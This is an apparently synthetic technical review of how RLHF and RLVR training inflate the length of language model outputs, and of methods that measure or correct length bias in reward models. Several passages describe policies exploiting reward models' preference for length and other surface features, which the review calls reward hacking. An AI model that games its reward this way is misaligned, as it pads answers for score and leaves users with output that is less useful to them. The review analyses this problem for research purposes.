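# Training language models to avoid unnecessary verbosity without losing helpful detail

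## Why training makes language models wordy

Large language models often write more than a task needs. A chatbot asked to convert miles to kilometres may restate the question, give the number, explain the formula and offer further help. Most of that is verbosity, meaning text that one could delete without making the response less correct, useful or safe for the person who asked. Helpful elaboration is text beyond the bare answer that benefits the reader, such as a reason, a warning or a worked step. Training causes much of this verbosity, and researchers have tried many training methods to remove it while keeping helpful elaboration.

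A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and samples one. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing the next step is called a policy, and researchers also use that term for the language model being trained. The response ends when the model samples a special stop token, which can happen at any step, so any training that shifts the token probabilities can also change the length of responses.

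Many recent models write a reasoning trace, followed by a visible answer for the user to read. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this format in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, which writes its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and then gives its final answer. A long trace takes computing time, and a long visible answer also requires more of the reader's attention.

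Most recent length-control experiments study reasoning traces in mathematics. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) compared its method with four published models trained for shorter reasoning, and tested them only on competition math problems in that comparison. A program can check the final number in such problems, and nobody needs the working as an explanation. Medical advice can't be checked this way, and its reader may need the sentences that a shorter version drops, so results on reasoning traces may not carry over to visible answers.

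### Learning from preferences

No program can check whether an explanation is good, so developers collect preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The label may come from a paid rater, from votes on a website or from another model. On these pairs they train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

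P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Each response's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference, so if longer responses win somewhat more often, the reward model can fit the labels better by adding a little to the score for each extra line.

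In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy that best balances the scores against this penalty. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A small error in the scores can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. For example, if β is 0.1 and the reward model scores a padded answer 0.2 higher than the plain version, training to the optimum multiplies the probability of the padded answer relative to the plain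 one by about 7.4.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It has the same problem because it uses the same pairs, and Lamparth and colleagues cite published findings of verbosity under both methods.

### Learning from checked answers

Mathematics and programming allow a different reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes an advantage for each:

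advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model makes four attempts at a problem and one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all four attempts are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. Developers also use GRPO with a reward model's scores instead of 1s and 0s.

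### Length growth under RLHF

Researchers noticed early that RLHF lengthened responses, and largely dismissed this as an artefact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the increase to the reward model. They trained Llama-7B, a small model even then, on three sets of preference pairs. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. Stack took its labels from upvotes on technical questions. In RLCD, a model wrote the better and worse responses to each conversation under different instructions. All the results concern visible answers.

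| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Labels that match "the longer one wins" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
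| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

*A Long Way to Go* sorted responses by length into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after RLHF within each bin, to measure how much of the gain was unrelated to length. On WebGPT, responses of a given length scored hardly any better after RLHF than before, so nearly all of the gain came from responses getting longer. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, partly because responses there started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

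They then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has exactly L tokens, and ran PPO again. On WebGPT, the model trained with this length-only reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned reward.

The win rates come from OpenAI models simulating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves be biased towards length. Length alone was also not enough to win. When they sampled eight answers from the starting model for each WebGPT question and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. They hypothesize that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy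 lengthened its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The labels favor longer responses only slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines another set of human preferences where the difference is even smaller, with chosen responses averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Reward models can greatly amplify this preference. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward model continued to score the two responses about equally in most pairs. The pairs on which it became confident were mostly those where the longer response had won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. A reward model can easily learn to favor length from a few thousand comparisons, but the other qualities raters valued are much harder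 to learn.

They also tried to stop responses from getting longer by strengthening the KL penalty, leaving out long samples, or adding a length term to the reward. Wherever training worked, responses were still longer than the starting model's, and with the length term, training failed on two of the three datasets. Changing the data had more effect. On Stack, they removed pairs until the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average and beat ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the same balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

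Length is one of several surface features with this effect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists bold text, exclamation marks and paragraph breaks. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that covers them all. In their account, a single score is a compressed summary of many human values that retains surface features, and producing those features is easier for the policy than reasoning better.

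These reward models date from 2023, and some newer ones don't have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on grade-school math with answers of varying wordiness. One built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, scored wordier answers higher, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and scored them lower.

Even so, training with a recent reward model can make answers much longer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with plain GRPO as a baseline for their length-control method, GR3. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model released in 2025, and the model's thinking mode was off, so the figures describe visible answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of demanding user requests judged by a language model, mean length rose from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and the score from 77.2 to 90.6. The GR3 run reached 92.8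 with 1,178 tokens, so the higher score did not require the extra length.

For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the apparent benefit depended heavily on the test. Plain GRPO raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.8. But on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat responses, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

### Length growth under RLVR

Traces often grow under RLVR too, even though the checking program gives a correct answer a reward of 1 regardless of the trace's length. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the length and accuracy of R1-Zero's responses rose together during training, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports the same pattern in a range of open models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also reports that some unstable runs produced repetition and mixed-language gibberish, which made the traces longer without deepening the reasoning.

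Some of the growth is useful, because a longer trace has room for a second approach or a check that catches a slip, and either gives the model another chance to reach the correct answer. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) measured how many reasoning states a trace covered and found that this number had a correlation above 0.96 with the trace's length. Accuracy rose as well. But the share of distinct states tended to fall as traces grew, so later tokens added less exploration than earlier ones.

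Limits on length also affect training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that a trace that hits the limit receives zero reward even if its reasoning was sound. Developers have responded by allowing longer traces. One project raised its limit in steps from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, and performance improved at each step. Two others settled at typical lengths of about 5,000 and 9,000 tokens.

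Training does not always make responses longer. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), length rises when longer responses are more likely to be correct and falls when shorter ones are, which can depend on the training problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, wrote shorter and shorter responses when it trained on one problem set alone, and longer ones when harder mathematics was added. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced responses almost to zero length, as the model learned to answer questions about sound without any reasoning.

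Another part of the growth comes from a detail of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that GRPO as first published divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example above, each wrong attempt had an advantage of −0.58. Each token in a 200-token wrong attempt therefore receives a push of about −0.0029, while each token in a 1,000-token one receives about −0.0006. Because long wrong attempts are discouraged less per token, wrong responses tend to grow longer over many updates. Among right responses, the same division encourages short ones more strongly.

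Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's definition doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and drops the standard deviation from the advantage. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on competition mathematics, it made wrong responses substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. Length still rose with reward, so the faulty division explains only some of the growth.

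Other measurements show the same trend. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained only on right ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports a small check on 100 grade-school problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones had stayed at about 212. Dividing by length probably does not explain the doubling that Li and colleagues saw in Qwen3-8B, because the GRPO objective they write down does not include it. The reward model is the likelier cause.

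Traces also lengthen on problems that the model could already solve. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on mathematics. At various points in training, they selected test problems that the model already answered reliably, then tracked its responses to those problems. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, but by step 400 the responses were 40 to 45% longer than the shortest average that had met the accuracy requirement. Repeated phrases and words of hesitation and self-correction had also become more frequent.

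Training didn't correct this because the advantages are zero once every attempt at an easy problem succeeds. That problem then stops affecting training, while hard problems continue to change parameters used for both. When Wan and colleagues trained only on hard problems, the excess grew to between 50 and 58%, which supports this explanation. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) similarly concludes from a separate experiment that habits useful for handling uncertainty on hard problems carry over to easy ones.

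### Why length cannot simply be removed

Longer responses are often better because they contain more of what the reader wanted. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people and scoring guides assess quality, used pairs of generated texts in which one was deliberately made better than the other. Human judges picked the better text 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of their comparisons, so a preference for length would have looked almost the same as a preference for quality. The researchers then reversed which text was longer and asked annotators to judge again, but this could not cleanly separate the two preferences because rewriting a text to a new length may also change its quality.

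This link between length and quality also explains why the reward model lost accuracy when Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length. Balancing removed some of the model's information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues argue more generally that features such as length carry some information about quality and correlate with one another, so correcting for length alone can push the policy towards a different flaw. In their RLHF experiment, a length penalty shortened the responses but also made them overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

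Wan and colleagues note that a branch that looks redundant in a long reasoning trace can lead to the solution on a hard problem, even though exploring such branches wastes tokens on an easy one. A penalty based on token count lowers the score as much for a necessary warning as for a repeated sentence of the same length.

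## Deciding which elaboration is necessary

Before training a model to leave out unnecessary text, someone has to label which text is unnecessary. Token counts can't supply these labels, but a labeller can apply three tests to each passage of an answer:

- Deletion: without the passage, does the reader lose a fact, reason or warning that they need?
- Repetition: does the passage repeat something already in the question or the answer?
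- Reader: would this person, having made this request, want it?

These tests suit visible answers, which are the subject of all the results below. In a reasoning trace, text is necessary if it helps the model reach a correct answer.

### Labelling one answer

Suppose a user asks, "How do I undo my last git commit?" Git is a program that records the history of a project's files, and a commit is one entry in that history. A model replies with the five sentences in this table.

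| Sentence | Label for a beginner | Label for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| "You want to undo your last Git commit." | Cut: repeats the question | Cut: repeats the question |
| "A commit is a saved snapshot of your project." | Keep: explains what the command removes | Cut: the expert knows this |
| "Run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`." | Keep: answers the question | Keep: answers the question |
| "Don't use `--hard` in place of `--soft`, because it also deletes your changes." | Keep: prevents a costly mistake | Optional: the expert probably knows this |
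| "Let me know if you need help with anything else!" | Cut: the user can ask anyway | Cut: the user can ask anyway |

The definition of a commit is hard to label as necessary or unnecessary. Someone who asks how to undo a commit has already made one and knows the word. But a beginner may not realise that the commit is separate from the files, and the definition helps explain why the commit can disappear while their work stays.

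The label for the warning depends on the command as well as the reader. With `--soft`, Git removes the commit but leaves the user's changes in place. A beginner might later find the `--hard` version on a website and lose work by running it. If the answer itself recommended `--hard`, the warning would be worth keeping for the expert too, because Git would overwrite uncommitted edits and might have no copy of them.

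Labelling existing sentences also doesn't identify missing information. If the user has already shared the commit with colleagues, removing it from the history can disrupt their work, so it is usually better to use `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses the old one. None of the five sentences mentions this, and a trainer who only labels sentences for removal would never reward a model for adding it.

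### Automating the deletion test

*ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) turns the deletion test into an automatic measure. It defines an answer as concise if removing any words would harm its meaning or accuracy. A language model writes three shorter versions of the answer: a summary in new words, a summary made of the answer's own sentences, and a copy without the inessential words. A model then checks whether each version keeps the meaning and details such as names and dates. The score is the average amount by which the three versions shorten the answer.

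To test the compression measure, the researchers took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write padded versions with the same facts. Three people rated how concise the answers were. The rank correlation between the measure's scores and these ratings was 0.63 when GPT-4o did the compressing, and between 0.47 and 0.54 when three other models did. Asking a GPT model to rate conciseness from 0 to 10 gave a correlation of −0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When people chose the more concise of two answers, the compression measure matched their choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that chose directly.

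Models therefore seem better at shortening an answer than at grading its conciseness, at least on this small dataset. But the padding consisted of repetition and filler, which are the easiest kinds of verbosity to detect. The measure also compares each shortened version with the original answer, not with what the user needed. The definition of a commit adds meaning to the Git answer, so the measure could count it as necessary even when the reader is an expert. Ghafari and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, where a financial disclosure or a teaching explanation looks redundant even though the reader needs it.

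### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, started from preferences and tried to separate the part that depends on length. They split the quality of a response into desirability and information mass:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the response. It covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and is defined as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured with conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much the response adds given the prompt.

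They used the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each prompt, wrote further answers under different instructions, and judged which answer was better. To vary desirability while keeping entropy roughly constant, they asked for biased, illogical or toxic answers. These won far less than half of their comparisons. Answers pasted three times in a row also won less than half, so GPT-4 didn't reward plain repetition.

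They then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, and recruited 25 people with expertise in language models as judges. Detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 61.6% when humans did, while concise answers won 16.0% and 10.8%. The human judges therefore shared GPT-4's preference for detail. All ten reward models they tested also gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest.

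Part of the human preference came from the difference in length. When Hu and colleagues replaced each reference with one from the same length range, the human win rate for concise answers rose to 29.6%, and the rate for detailed answers fell to 56.0%.

In another experiment, they asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges and compared them with the original references, which averaged 364 words.

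| Requested words | Mean words | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | Mean entropy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 0.506 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 0.576 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 0.605 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 0.622 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 0.635 |

The win rate falls for answers in the longest range, although entropy continues to rise. The paper suggests that very long answers become less desirable, for example because they are less consistent. If so, desirability depends on length, although the paper defines it as independent of length.

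The split between desirability and information mass is a poor guide to which sentences to cut. Desirability is supposed to exclude length, but one of the instructions for lowering it asked for lengthy answers with broad, unrelated details, which is a form of verbosity. Information mass is based on entropy, which doesn't depend on what the reader knows, so the definition of a commit adds the same amount for a beginner as for an expert.

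In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 judged answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive. It preferred an answer of more than 575 words, while humans preferred a much shorter one because the question was simple. Hu and colleagues explain that the extra length artificially inflated the information mass. Because padding inflates this measure, a trainer can't use it to separate padding from helpful elaboration. The human judges were assessing answers to other people's questions, so their votes don't directly show what the original users needed.

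### Benchmarks and studies of over-long answers

Labelling is easier when a very short answer is clearly enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 prompts of this kind in a benchmark called YapBench. Sixty are empty or unclear messages such as "help", 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command. For each prompt they wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They score a response by its excess characters:

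YapScore = max(0, response length − baseline length)

A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three categories. GPT-5, for example, had medians of 272.5 extra characters on unclear messages, 8.5 on facts and 21 on code, which gives an index of 100.7. Across 76 models, the index ranged from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). Excess length also varied by category, with GPT-4o writing a median of 48.5 extra characters on facts and 395.5 on code.

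One prompt asked for the Git command that displays the status of the working directory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered `git status`, then explained the output, showed an example and listed several variants. Most of that seems unnecessary for someone who asked only for the command.

The same scoring works badly for the question about undoing a commit. If the baseline were the 23-character command, the warning about `--hard` would add 74 characters to the score and the closing offer would add only 48. Training a model to lower its YapScore would therefore reward dropping the warning more than dropping the offer. YapBench also doesn't check correctness, so a short wrong answer can score as well as a short right one. Borisov and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines are partly subjective and plan to add tasks where detail is helpful so that the benchmark doesn't reward excessive brevity.

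In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues counted how often models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordier answers were often less accurate, and wordiness correlated with signs that the model was uncertain.

Excess length matters most if it makes answers harder to use. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,851 exchanges between undergraduates and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. The researchers used a language model to find 1,718 moments of confusion, such as a student repeating a question, and looked at what the student wrote after the tutor's reply. Students were more likely to show understanding after replies with concrete elaboration, such as an example or an analogy. They were less likely to show understanding,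 and more likely to be confused again, after longer replies.

This supports judging elaboration by its content, but the study is correlational. A difficult question could cause both a long reply and further confusion, even if the length did no harm.

Readers may also value text they don't fully read. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which 11 people asked chatbots health questions. Participants tended to scan the longer answers for relevant information, and some missed questions the chatbot had asked them. When the researchers asked about length, participants still tended to value the longer, more comprehensive answers. Preference labels would record that opinion but not the skimming.

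### Making length a condition

If labels don't account for differences between readers, training can turn a modest majority preference into a fixed style. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the Git answer with the definition of a commit and 40% prefer it without. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits these labels is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of including the definition by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 60. A policy that was equally likely to write either version before training would then include the definition about 98% of the time.

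The trainer can avoid this by stating the user's level of expertise in the prompt. The reward model can then learn to favour including the definition for beginners and omitting it for experts. Without that information, the two groups give conflicting labels for identical prompts.

A length limit is another possible condition, and a program can easily check whether a response obeys it. But the limit doesn't specify which details to keep. In the Git answer, for example, the restatement and the command total 13 words, while the command and the warning total 18. Only the less useful pair, as written, fits a limit of 15 words.

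*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, argues that many requests don't imply a definite length. The request "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages. The researchers added maximum word counts to prompts and rebuilt existing preference pairs to match those limits.

Suppose a preferred answer has 120 words and the rejected one has 60. One new pair has a limit of 130 words, which both answers satisfy, so the original label stands. Another has a random limit between 60 and 120 words, which the longer answer breaks, so the shorter answer becomes the preferred one. If the originally preferred answer is the shorter one, it stays preferred under both limits.

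They built 5,954 new pairs this way from 2,977 human-written ones. They then used DPO to train models on both the original and new pairs, a method they call length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). To test the models, they added a length limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Each response was compared with that answer and lost automatically if it exceeded the limit. The last column below shows results for prompts without an added limit.

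| Model and training | Responses over the limit | Win rate with limits | Mean words without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base, DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 211 |
| Llama2-70B-Base, LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 220 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat, DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 218 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat, LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 242 |
| Llama3-8B-Base, DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 188 |
| Llama3-8B-Base, LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 158 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 308 |
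| Llama3-8B-Instruct, LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 285 |

LIFT made models much better at keeping to length limits, and some of the gain in win rate came from avoiding the automatic losses for exceeding them. By comparison, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 49.3% of the limits. At its stronger setting, a version of DPO that penalises length regardless of the prompt shortened Llama2-70B-Base's responses, but they still exceeded 45.0% of the limits. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, models trained with ordinary DPO exceeded almost all of them, while those trained with LIFT exceeded fewer than 10%.

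However, LIFT made both Llama2 models wordier when the prompt stated no limit. It mainly trained models to follow a limit, and had no consistent effect on response length without one. The researchers also used a single wording for the instruction and tested only maximum lengths. *LARFT* (2026), a later attempt to train models to follow length instructions, describes precise limits as a persistent challenge.

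### The verbosity setting in GPT-5

Developers may want to adjust length without writing a limit into every prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced a verbosity setting that can be low, medium (the default) or high. A separate setting controls how much the model reasons before answering, so a developer can request extensive reasoning and a brief answer. Explicit instructions override the verbosity setting. If a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should write five paragraphs at every level, though their length may vary.

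OpenAI illustrates its verbosity setting with the question "Why is the sky blue?" The low-verbosity answer is one paragraph, but it still explains why the sky isn't violet and why sunsets look red. The high-verbosity answer adds haze, polarised light and the skies of other planets. A physics student might want these additions, but a parent answering a child's question might not.

OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends high verbosity for audits, teaching and handing work to someone else. In one example, the smaller model gpt-5-mini wrote a program to sort a million random numbers. It used 575 output tokens at low verbosity, 943 at medium and 2,381 at high. These counts probably include hidden reasoning, because the low-verbosity program is much too short to account for 575 tokens.

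The high-verbosity program also has command-line options and a second sorting method, neither of which was requested in the prompt. The setting therefore changed the program as well as the explanation around it. OpenAI claims that the setting changes length and depth while preserving correctness and reasoning quality, but the guide's only evidence is the sorting program and a poem.

In these two documents, OpenAI discloses the setting's values, default and intended uses, and how it relates to explicit instructions. It doesn't describe any training data or reward for the setting, or say whether it trained GPT-5 specifically to respond to the three levels or passes the chosen level to the model as an ordinary instruction. The guide lists gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano as supported. Neither document covers later models, so they don't show whether OpenAI's current models keep the setting.

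## Removing length bias from reward models and preference losses

If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores at equal quality, developers can correct the scores before they train the policy. Most correction methods treat a score as the sum of two parts:

score = quality + length bias

A developer sees only the sum, so every method must assume something about which part comes from length. All the results below concern visible answers. The results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest because they come from older, mostly small models.

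### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest assumption is that each token adds the same amount, α, to the score. The correction then subtracts α times the number of tokens.

Suppose an answer of 500 tokens scores 3.2 and an answer of 200 tokens to the same question scores 2.8. Subtracting 0.2 per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 2.2 and 2.4, so the short answer now ranks higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the long answer's chance of being preferred falls from 60% to 45%. The effect on a policy can be much larger. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, training to the optimum on the original scores multiplies the probability of the long answer relative to the short one by about 55. Training on the corrected scores multiplies it by about 0.14.

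Any length penalty above about 0.13 per 100 tokens reverses the order of the two responses, whatever the longer one's extra 300 tokens contain. The reversal is right if those tokens restate the question and repeat the conclusion, but wrong if they warn a patient not to combine two medicines.

The right α also depends on the reward model, because reward models use different scales. The RewardBench2 benchmark tests whether reward models rank a good response above worse ones. In figures from *One Bias After Another*, the average gap between good and bad responses on that benchmark was 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A penalty of 0.2 per 100 tokens therefore has nearly four times as much influence on the second model's rankings.

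### Training a second predictor to absorb the bias

A developer can avoid choosing α by training a second predictor to learn the bias and then throwing it away. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, did this with a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the outputs of several models:

combined score ∝ main expert's score × bias-only expert's score

The main expert had 7 billion parameters, and the bias-only expert had 560 million. The bias-only expert also had a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. The researchers added random noise to the bias-only expert's input, which blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged. They trained both experts together on the same preference pairs, and used only the main expert to score responses during PPO.

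Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which shows why this can work. If the bias-only expert predicts the winner from its length, the combined prediction is close to the label, so training on that pair changes the main expert little. When the shorter response wins, the main expert has to learn to predict the label from something other than length.

On HH, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, ordinary PPO raised the mean length of one policy's responses from 513 to 689. With the main expert as the reward model, the mean was 586, so the correction prevented a little over half the increase. (The lengths are probably in characters, since the researchers capped responses at 512 tokens.) Human judges gave the corrected policy a 57.5% win rate against the ordinary one, counting ties as half a win, but they compared only a limited number of responses.

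This loss does not single out length, so the bias-only expert can absorb any feature that is easy to learn. It picked the preferred response in about 67% of HH pairs, less than one percentage point below the main expert. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferred response is the longer one in only about 58% of pairs in a test set drawn from the same collection. The discarded bias-only expert had therefore probably learned more than length, and some of that may have been useful.

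Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made length explicit. Their reward model has two output heads on one network, a quality head Q and a length head L. The sum of the two has to fit the preference labels, and an extra loss pushes the heads apart:

length loss = |correlation of Q with token count| − correlation of L with token count

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head correlates perfectly with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head.

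A judge that favors long answers could hide a failure of this method, so the researchers compared policies at equal length. They ran many training configurations and recorded the best score that each method reached at each response length. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token gave better results than using the uncorrected reward model, and *ODIN* did better still, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. *ODIN*'s advantage over the fixed penalty is less certain because limited computing power allowed fewer runs with the penalty.

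They also tried to control length by adjusting the reinforcement learning settings. A stronger KL penalty kept responses short, but the policy improved less over its starting point. Allowing smaller changes in each PPO update added about 2.5 points at equal length. Capping the reward helped only with careful tuning.

*ODIN* calculates its correlations over batches that mix different prompts. Some prompts need an essay and others a single number, so a score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. ODIN's loss can also remove some of the credit for helpful elaboration, as can Singhal and colleagues' balancing of pairs by length.

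### Estimating the length curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected the scores of finished reward models without retraining them. They collected a large set of scored responses and estimated the average score m at each length. For two responses A and B, the corrected gap is:

(score of A − score of B) − (m at A's length − m at B's length)

Their main method estimates m at a given length by fitting a straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the most weight to those closest in length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The resulting curve can bend, unlike a fixed penalty.

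The same two answers scored 3.2 and 2.8, a gap of 0.4. If 500-token responses average 3.0 and 200-token responses average 2.4, the expected gap is 0.6, so the corrected gap is −0.2 and the short answer ranks higher. If the averages are 2.8 and 2.6, the corrected gap is +0.2 and the long answer still ranks higher. The correction therefore changes little when a reward model has little length bias, as Huang and colleagues found in their experiments.

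They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, and found that the correction raised scores by an average of 3.11 points. They also used corrected scores to label pairs for DPO. In all four combinations of policy and reward model, this raised AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts the judge's verdicts for differences in length. The correction takes 30 seconds on one processor for about 300,000 responses.

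The method assumes that there are enough responses near each length and that the bias changes gradually with length, which are both plausible for a large dataset. It also assumes that the true difference in quality averages zero for any pair of lengths, so that long answers are on average no better than short ones. This is doubtful, because the human judges in Hu and colleagues' study preferred detailed answers. If 500-token answers deserve 0.3 more on average because they contain more of what readers need, the curve includes that 0.3 and the correction removes it as bias.

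Zhao and colleagues built a similar curve into the training of the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. They train a small network that receives only the length of a response. Its loss is −|correlation between its output and the reward model's score|, so it learns the curve that best tracks the scores.
3. They train the reward model on the preference labels again, with an added loss of |correlation between its score and the curve|. The two models take turns, eight steps each, because the curve has to follow the changing scores.

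The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from HH and used them to relabel 8,000 more pairs for DPO. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both reward model and policy. GPT-4 judged each policy against the model they all started from.

| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter | Mean tokens after DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
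|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

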